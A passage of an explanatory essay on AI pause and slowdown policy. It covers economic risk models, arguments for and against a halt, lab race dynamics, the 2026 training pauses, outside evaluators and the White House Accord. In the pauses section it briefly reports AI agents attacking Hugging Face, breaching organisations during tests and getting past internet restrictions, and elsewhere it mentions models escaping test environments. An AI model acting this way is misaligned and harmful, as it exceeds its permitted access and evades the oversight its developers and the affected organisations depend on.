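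In the model, governments also have a reason to intervene. Companies bear only part of the damage they might cause, so they adopt the technology too quickly and sometimes start with the sectors where society has the most to lose. A tax that differs by sector would correct this. If that is impractical, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, and letting companies in other sectors decide whether to adopt it.

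The slow timetable depends on the model's assumption that society learns equally fast however few sectors have adopted the technology. Gans (2024) examines the opposite case, in which regulators learn about harms from the real-world use of AI. Faster adoption is then generally better because it reveals harms sooner, and the argument is stronger when adoption is reversible. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning, and call for research on limited experiments.

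Their model is about adopting an existing technology in an economy without foreign rivals. It is therefore better evidence for releasing powerful AI models in stages, and keeping them out of some uses at first, than for halting the training of new ones.

### How much risk growth and longer life can justify

The possible damage in that model is large but measured in lost output, whereas *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) considers human extinction. In its first model, each year of using an advanced AI raises consumption at a rate *g* and carries a probability δ of ending humanity. Society should keep using the AI until the value of a year of life, expressed in years' worth of consumption, rises to *g*/δ. That value is currently about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average annual consumption is about $40,000.

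If *g* is 10% and δ is 1%, society should stop when the value of a year of life reaches *g*/δ, which is 10. How soon this happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and society should run the AI for 40 years. This makes people 55 times richer and gives humanity a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, and society should stop after 4.5 years, with people 57% richer and a total risk of 4%. If δ is 2%, *g*/δ falls to 5, and society should not start the AI for either value of γ. Jones says that these values of δ are "completely made up", so the useful result is how much the answer depends on δ and γ.

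His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. It also allows for a "singularity", in which consumption becomes infinite, and for medical advances that cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
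|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Jones considers the top row unappealing, and economists usually assume that γ is above 1. In the lower rows, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, but longer lives justify a large one because they add years of life, which is also what extinction would take away. Jones discounts future well-being at 2% a year, half of which reflects the death rate. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more and so justifies an extinction risk of about 25%, even without any growth.

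These high figures depend on comparing using AI with never using it. In the model, the death rate without AI stays at 1% forever. If ordinary medicine would eventually lower it as much as AI would, or if society could use the AI later at less risk, the benefit of taking the risk now would be much smaller. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while safety research lowers the risk. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and notes that people who disagree would accept less risk.

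### How long to wait

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to draw attention to the dangers of advanced AI, examines delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The paper considers only the interests of people now alive, who can expect to live about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, which means any *x* below 97%. Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. The result depends heavily on how much longer people would live if the launch succeeded. If success extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

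Launching immediately may still be worse than launching later, so Bostrom also calculates how long it is best to wait. During the wait, safety research cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people continue to die of other causes. The table gives some of the optimal waits from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly cut in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
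|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The longest waits occur when the risk is high and safety research is fairly slow. Faster research makes the risk low enough sooner, and very slow research reduces it too little to justify waiting. In this model one should launch when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after launch and *r* is now the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. With an initial risk of 20% and a yearly cut of 10%, one should wait eight months and then launch with an 18.6% chance that everyone dies.

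Bostrom's waits are considerably shorter because of one simplification, which turns a remaining life expectancy of 40 years into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year. He also gives the number of deaths as 170,000 a day, which is only about 0.76% a year of some 8.2 billion people. This rate is lower because most deaths come late in life. Putting it into his formula lowers the threshold from 18.6% to about 6% and lengthens the wait from eight months to about 11 years. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it would still be years.

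The optimal wait also depends on how people value the future. When the initial risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting the future by 3% a year raises the optimal wait from zero to 29 years, because centuries of additional life count for less. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life today, the optimal wait returns to zero.

In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have a system capable of superintelligence and can study it directly. The best policy is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice leaves out any danger before full deployment. But the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 happened during an evaluation, and a system that helps build its successor can cause trouble before it is fully deployed.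 If studying the finished system is dangerous, a pause that begins only once the system exists may come too late.

The paper's largest omission is future generations, which Bostrom leaves out deliberately. He notes that his 2003 work showed that very long delays could be justified if they lower the risk of extinction and if people who do not yet exist count. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is 58 and so has less time to wait than most, but in *Full speed ahead* he still calls the paper's case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Defenders of Bostrom's approach reply that voters and governments already give little weight to people not yet conceived. That may describe politics accurately, but it does not show that governments are right.

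Models of this kind are also easy to get wrong. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extended Jones's model to decisions about pausing. In August 2025, Houlden reported that a coding error had affected the original results. With the corrected code, a pause was optimal for some settings where it had not been in the first version. None of these papers can settle whether to halt AI development, and Bostrom states that his does not support any particular policy. They are more useful for showing which assumptions a person must hold to favour or oppose a halt.

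Supporters can use these models to make a general case that a few steps in AI development might do permanent and extreme damage, that companies would not bear most of that damage, and that a delay of some years would do little harm compared with what is at stake, provided that people use it to learn. Opponents mainly dispute that people would use the delay to learn, and they point to drawbacks that the models leave out.

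### Compute overhang

A halt on training alone does not stop chip makers from making chips or researchers from finding better algorithms. The computing power that builds up during a halt, called compute overhang, allows a sudden jump in capability when the halt ends. If, for example, chips and algorithms together quadrupled the effective size of the largest possible training run each year, the first run after a three-year halt could be 4³ = 64 times as large as the last one before it. Developers would skip the intermediate models, on which they might have found and corrected problems while the stakes were lower. *Pause For Thought*, the blog Astral Codex Ten's overview of the 2023 debate, presents this as a reason why a pause could be counterproductive. Bostrom mentions the more extreme possibility that a halt lasts until people can run dangerous models on consumer hardware, at which point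 nobody could control those models.

If the jump from the overhang raises the chance of disaster after the wait from 10% to 15%, waiting is better only if research has at least a 48% chance of revealing a real danger. In the earlier illustration, which left out the overhang, that threshold was 15%.

The size of the jump depends on how the halt is designed. Governments could raise the limit in steps when the halt ends, so that no developer may immediately train a model 64 times as large. They could also limit new chips and data centres, and companies would have less reason to buy chips they could not use for training. Neither measure removes the problem, because companies would still want chips to run existing models, and better algorithms would gradually weaken any cap on computing power. At the rate assumed here, a six-month pause would allow only a doubling. The risk of a jump is therefore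 a much stronger objection to a long halt that ends abruptly than to a short one.

### Safety research without new models

A halt meant to give safety researchers time could slow their work, because they may need new models to make progress. The AI researcher Nora Belrose made this argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), a response to the pause letter of that year. She expected a pause to bring a "winter" in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. She thought much earlier theoretical work had misled the field, including an analogy between training an AI and biological evolution, which she considers debunked. She feared that "plausible-sounding-but-false speculations" would become accepted wisdom without experiments on new models to correct them.

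A commenter on Belrose's essay objected that she had put the burden of proof in the wrong place. The commenter argued that most technologies carry practically no risk of catastrophe, so anyone who grants that AI carries a significant risk should have to justify going ahead. This objection is fair, but it does not show that research would advance during a pause.

A more direct reply is that halting frontier development would leave researchers with all the existing models. The models of late 2026 are far more capable than those available when Belrose wrote, and they have shown some of the behaviour that safety researchers want to understand, including breaking out of test environments. Developers could also give safety work a larger share of their computing power, though a halt alone would not make them do so.

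During a halt, researchers can learn a great deal from existing models they have barely studied. But they will probably learn more slowly the longer it lasts, and some dangers may appear only in stronger systems. A halt is easier to defend if its supporters can name the experiments they expect to complete during it.

### Losing the lead

If the most careful developers stop and the others do not, the most dangerous systems still get built, but by less careful developers. *Pause For Thought* gives two versions of this objection. The first is that if America pauses and China does not, America ends the pause where it began, but with a smaller lead. The second is that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so a badly enforced one would penalise those companies.

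Belrose's critics suggested that a national pause could be a stopgap until governments agree on stronger international rules. Belrose, who also opposed a global pause, replied under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that one was highly unlikely and that people couldn't simply assume a stopgap would lead to it. She thought the question was whether a failed stopgap would be worse than no pause at all.

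Supporters can avoid much of this objection by making the halt conditional on others joining it. A leading developer can also slow down alone for as long as its lead lasts. Bostrom considers this relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement agency and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but he puts such leads at only a few months. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

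A lead also has little safety value unless the developer that holds it is willing to slow down and risk losing it. A careful developer that never slows down, for fear of losing its place, takes much the same risks as a careless one. Anyone who opposes a halt because the right people are ahead should therefore be able to say when those people would use their lead to stop.

### Lives and wealth lost to delay

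About 170,000 people die each day, so delaying a technology that could prevent nearly all deaths by a year would lead to about 62 million deaths. This is the most serious moral argument against a halt, and supporters cannot answer it by saying that caution does no harm. Those deaths equal about 0.76% of the world's population. On these assumptions, and counting only people now alive, a year's delay would save as many expected lives as it loses if it reduced the risk of human extinction by about three-quarters of a percentage point.

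Few delays would lead to that many additional deaths. The figure assumes that superintelligence would end almost all deaths immediately, but Bostrom himself notes that new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach people around the world. Most proposals for a halt would also leave existing AI available for medical research. The number of additional deaths depends on how much of the medical benefit requires the step that governments would forbid, which nobody knows.

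The loss of wealth is a weaker objection, at least for rich countries. In Jones's lower rows, even unlimited consumption justifies a risk of only a few per cent. Poor people have more to gain from growth, and he expects them to be more willing to gamble for it. Bostrom makes a similar point about the old and the sick, who may not live to benefit from a later, safer launch. If healthy people in rich countries agreed to a halt, people who are poor, old or sick would lose the most. That is a reason to fund medical treatment and economic development during the halt, though this would make up for only part of what some people would lose.

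Regulation can also do harm before it takes effect. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. Vague threats of a halt might discourage useful work in the same way, which is a reason to prefer rules that name a few dangerous steps over rules that leave every developer unsure whether they apply.

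### Power in the hands of the enforcer

An authority that can stop anyone from training a powerful model must monitor data centres everywhere and be able to shut them down. Bostrom warns that building such an authority could push the world towards totalitarianism. A halt that exempts national security could be worse in some ways, because it would move AI work from companies to armed forces, which have less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. A government that alone possessed advanced AI might also use it against its opponents.

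Supporters of a halt reply that an unrestrained race also concentrates power. Whoever first controlled a superintelligence could have far more power than any inspectorate, and citizens would have had no vote on whether to create it. Frontier training also happens in a few very large facilities, so inspectors can monitor those without monitoring the public.

The second reply holds only while training needs such facilities. If better algorithms allowed a small company to build a dangerous model, enforcement would have to reach much further into private life. The reply also depends on governments accepting inspection of their own military projects, which they rarely welcome. A halt with no military exemption would protect citizens better from abuse of power but would be harder to negotiate.

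### A temporary halt that never ends

Bostrom also fears that a brief moratorium could become permanent. Officials who have to approve a risky launch may prefer to leave it to next year, then face the same choice again. He compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The delays could continue even if each decision seemed reasonable, because the people in charge at any time would mostly be neither very old nor very sick, and so could wait. Competition would normally end the delays, but a tightly enforced global halt would remove the competition.

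Some past moratoria on research have ended. Scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments within a couple of years, and the US government ended a 2014 pause in funding for certain gain-of-function research in 2017. Both were far narrower than a halt on frontier AI, and neither required rival powers to agree on when to resume. A fixed expiry date would help end an AI halt, because governments would have to act to extend it rather than to end it.

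Supporters can also argue that a ban that lasts too long is the lesser mistake, because a later generation can repeal it but no one can undo extinction. This is Arrow and Fisher's argument again, and it has the same limits, because people who die during an unnecessary ban cannot benefit from its repeal. Bostrom also notes that a pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people unwilling to accept one when they need it.

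### Disputes about facts and values

Some of these disagreements would shrink with better evidence, while others would remain between people who agreed on every fact.

| Dispute | Facts or values | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Would waiting reveal a real danger? | Facts | Whether safety findings on existing models hold for stronger ones |
| How large would the compute overhang be? | Facts | Chip purchases and progress in algorithms under a limit |
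| Would rivals stop? | Facts | Whether other governments accept inspection |
| How likely is catastrophe? | Facts | Tests and incidents, but no record of comparable systems |
| How much risk is greater wealth or longer life worth? | Mostly values | The risks that people accept in their own lives |
| Do people who do not yet exist count? | Values | Moral argument |
| Is the power of an enforcer more dangerous than that of a winning developer? | Both | The record of similar agencies, and how much one prizes liberty over safety |
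| Would it be a tragedy never to build superintelligence? | Both | What it could achieve, and whether people want that future |

The factual disputes are not necessarily easier to settle. Nobody can measure the chance of extinction from a system that does not exist, and two experts may hold estimates of 1% and 50% for years without any event proving either wrong. People's values also affect how much a difference between estimates matters. With γ at 2 and a halved death rate, risks of 1% and 5% are both acceptable in Jones's model, so two people who share those assumptions need not argue about which figure is right. Either figure would be far too high for someone who expects no medical gains and puts great weight on future generations.

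## Voluntary limits among laboratories

Voluntary limits are the quickest to adopt because a laboratory can limit its own work without waiting for a parliament or a treaty. They are also the easiest to drop, and whether they last depends largely on what each laboratory expects its rivals to do.

### A race that punishes caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

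If none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those cases it has only added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), so the chance of a disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*.

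The paper has similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the resulting chance of a disaster when µ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

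Nobody can measure µ or *e* for real laboratories, so only the comparisons are useful. Fewer teams and less enmity make the race safer here. Knowing rivals' progress makes it more dangerous, because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to cut its precautions to stay ahead.

Each team in this model decides once and cannot respond to the others. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two companies that can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, a fraction of the companies' top speed. When the leader's capability gets ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, they can hold back without government enforcement, and racing is no longer stable. For risks in between, either racing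 or restraint can be stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

Profit alone may not justify restraint until the risk is alarmingly high. If the yearly risk is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety, the two companies do at least as well by pacing themselves together as by racing together when λ ≥ (1 − *g*) × *k*, where *k* is the rate at which profits grow if both race. If *k* is 20% a year and safety advances at half of top speed (*g* = 0.5), λ must be at least 10% a year. At 3% a year, both companies would prefer to race, although almost everyone else would find that risk intolerable. The model includes only lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also cared about harm to society would find restraint easier.

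*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, the first to finish gains so much that competitors race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. The two models differ mainly in how much a company loses by coming second, and that loss is probably large if AI systems can build their own successors.

Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. So although knowing who is ahead may encourage gambling, an agreement is more stable when companies learn promptly that a rival has broken it.

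### Stopping if the others stop

In July 2026 Axios described the laboratories' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by continuing, whether or not the other stops. Many laboratory employees describe something closer to an assurance game, in which each laboratory would prefer to stop if it were sure the others would too. The table shows illustrative payoffs to one laboratory.

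| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory stops | 4 | 0 |
| Laboratory continues | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival stops, stopping is worth 4*p* and continuing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Stopping is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. This condition is hard to meet with several rivals. If each of four rivals is 90% likely to stop, the chance that all four stop is only 66% (0.9⁴), just below the threshold.

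A laboratory can pledge to stop for only as long as its rivals do. This conditional pledge requires less confidence in the rivals than an unconditional one, because the laboratory can resume if one of them cheats and so avoid most of the loss from having stopped alone. If it notices cheating in time 80% of the time, it needs to be only about 29% sure that its rival will stop too. If it always notices in time, the pledge is never worse than continuing.

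Conditional pledges can work even in a prisoner's dilemma, but only if laboratories can monitor each other well enough. Suppose that continuing while the rival stops is worth 5 instead of 3. A laboratory that breaks its pledge gets 5 if the rival doesn't notice and 2 if it does, compared with 4 for keeping the pledge. Keeping the pledge is therefore better on average if the rival would notice a breach more than a third of the time.

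Voluntary limits need a clear condition for when they apply. An early limit was OpenAI's promise, in its 2018 charter, to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI would have decided for itself whether a rival qualified, so no rival could rely on the promise.

### Company safety policies

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The promise applied regardless of what rivals did, but each company chose its own thresholds and could later change them.

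Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, introduced public safety roadmaps and regular risk reports but dropped the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

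A reasonable defence of this change is that, if Anthropic would not have kept its promise under pressure, the public is better off knowing. But a condition based on Anthropic's lead is very different from one based on what rivals do. In a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest, two laboratories that are level would not pause under a policy based on a lead, even if both would prefer to stop together.

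### The training pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI suspended some of their work later that year, after their own systems caused trouble. OpenAI's first pauses came after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describe these pauses. Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after disclosing that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

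| Developer | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks; announced on 18 August | OpenAI's decision |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face attack | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | OpenAI's decision |
| Anthropic | Breaches during its own tests | External cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments; reported on 31 August | Anthropic's decision |
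| OpenAI | An agent that got past internet restrictions on 20 September | Training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools | No fixed length | OpenAI must be confident in new safeguards |

OpenAI's September pause was the broadest. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent contacted an outside chatbot during a training run. OpenAI stopped that run and then extended the pause to other work. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites.

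OpenAI set a condition for ending its September pause but no date. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI announced on 16 November that METR would assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This suggests that OpenAI had resumed large-scale training or was about to, but it is unclear whether or when the pause fully ended.

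These pauses show that a laboratory can stop expensive work quickly when it has a reason to, but they are much weaker evidence that laboratories would hold back for long while a rival gained on them. Each laboratory decided alone what to stop and when to resume, and the pauses with a known length lasted only weeks. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote around then that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

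### Two calls to pace the frontier

"Pacing the Frontier", the laboratory employees' letter of 28 July 2026, asked for US support for an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI progress. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this, according to Fortune. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter did not ask for a stop or a pause.

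The letter launched with 1,134 signatures from employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324, including Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Endorsing it required little of them because it did not commit any company to slow down.

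Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, though without halting training. In his view, a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to act as agents, so researchers could learn little from them about dangerous agents. He considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes one or two extra years of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

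He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI was doing more of the work of building new AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's hardware and cause damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, "employee-like" access, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
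2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the call too, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to slow automated AI research, which does not depend on public release. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis also expressed support.

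Meta and Nvidia did not join them. Mark Zuckerberg suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Nvidia would lose sales if its customers trained fewer models. Meta's refusal matters more to a pacing agreement because Meta develops frontier models itself.

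Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race produces bad outcomes but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has an interest in a slowdown that preserves its position. That is a good reason not to let Anthropic set the terms, though it doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong.

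Amodei partly accepts this. In a second essay on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation, including a speed limit on automated AI research, and said that Anthropic had begun to follow some of the principles voluntarily. But he also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could be built safely.

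Only the first of these reasons would disappear if everyone stopped. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. The answer would show whether Anthropic is in an assurance game. If Anthropic would continue even after all its rivals had stopped, assurance would not produce a full halt, though it might still slow the race.

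### Evaluators inside the laboratories

By early December 2026, outside evaluators were working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but only METR's access at Anthropic came close to what the companies had promised.

Anthropic announced that arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. The company's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

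Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement for evaluators, which includes owning no shares in the company they assess. Outside experts told Reuters that the companies still choose their own evaluators. Even an evaluator that owns no shares has a reason to be lenient if it hopes to be invited back.

OpenAI's programme began a month later and is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four assessors. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the methods meant to control them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the team's access as "scoped", but OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits on its work.

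Safety researchers complained that the assessors' access at OpenAI fell well short of an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

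Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of evaluators but judged that its programme did not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI had presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, a weaker commitment, without mentioning the pledge.

To verify any agreement to slow down, someone must see how each company uses its computers. An evaluator who studies selected models can find dangerous behaviour but cannot confirm that a company has not secretly started a large training run. None of OpenAI's four assessors has monitoring computer use as its main task.

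### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the text. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from hacking into other systems.
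2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and has problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that "it may make sense" to turn these steps into law later. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step".

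The accord is more useful than its length suggests, because it includes Meta and xAI and covers training as well as release. But compliance is voluntary, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that Trump also called the accord "morally binding", though it creates no new regulatory requirements. There is no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

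The larger gap, as far as a halt is concerned, is that the four layers include no capability threshold, no limit on the speed of development and no duty to stop if an auditor finds a serious problem. They also do not require a company to publish the auditor's report. A laboratory could comply with all four while developing AI as fast as it can, which probably explains why Meta and Nvidia could sign.

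### Competition law

Laboratories that agree to slow down together might break competition law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat an agreement between competitors to restrict output much as they treat price-fixing. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is more directly relevant because it forbids agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", unless they meet strict conditions, including that consumers get a fair share of the benefit.

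Good intentions are not a sufficient defence under United States antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price and argued that price competition would make buildings unsafe. The Supreme Court held that they could not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. Their agreement had served no safety purpose, but the case shows that the department may treat a joint decision to slow a technology as a conspiracy.

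A conditional pledge is useful because it helps rivals coordinate, but that also makes it legally awkward. A regulator may see an invitation to collude when a chief executive says publicly that the company will slow down if a named rival does too. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, because its managers had used a call with investors to set out terms for ending a price war with its only competitor.

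Several options carry less antitrust risk than an agreement among companies to slow down. A company can slow down on its own, as OpenAI did. Companies can jointly ask a government for regulation, which US law protects as petitioning, so a letter like "Pacing the Frontier" is much safer than a private agreement with the same aim. They can also adopt open safety standards, or ask the Justice Department to say in advance whether it would challenge a plan. It is uncertain how a court would treat an agreement to delay a training run until the model passed safety tests.

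In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to establish a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. But state legislators cannot exempt anyone from federal competition law, and Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful coordination needs government support. Congress could pass a narrow exemption for safety agreements that a public authority supervises. Supervision would be important because an agreement among the leading laboratories to slow down might also protect their profits from newcomers.

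### What biologists did in 1974

The recombinant DNA moratorium, one of FLI's precedents for its 2023 pause letter, began in July 1974 with a letter in *Science* from Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment that used the new technique of joining genes from different organisms: giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and putting genes from animal viruses into bacteria.

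Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with safety rules matched to the danger of each experiment, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The riskiest experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines in 1976.

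The scientists had good reasons to comply. The request was narrow and temporary, so they could continue most of their work. Several signers of the letter had invented the technique or were using it, so they were giving up their own experiments. Public agencies paid for most of the research and could withdraw the money. Many scientists also feared that politicians would impose harsher rules if they did not act first.

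Biologists also had little to gain from cheating, because their reward was a published discovery, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation. An AI laboratory can profit from a model without ever describing it in public, including by using it to build a better one.

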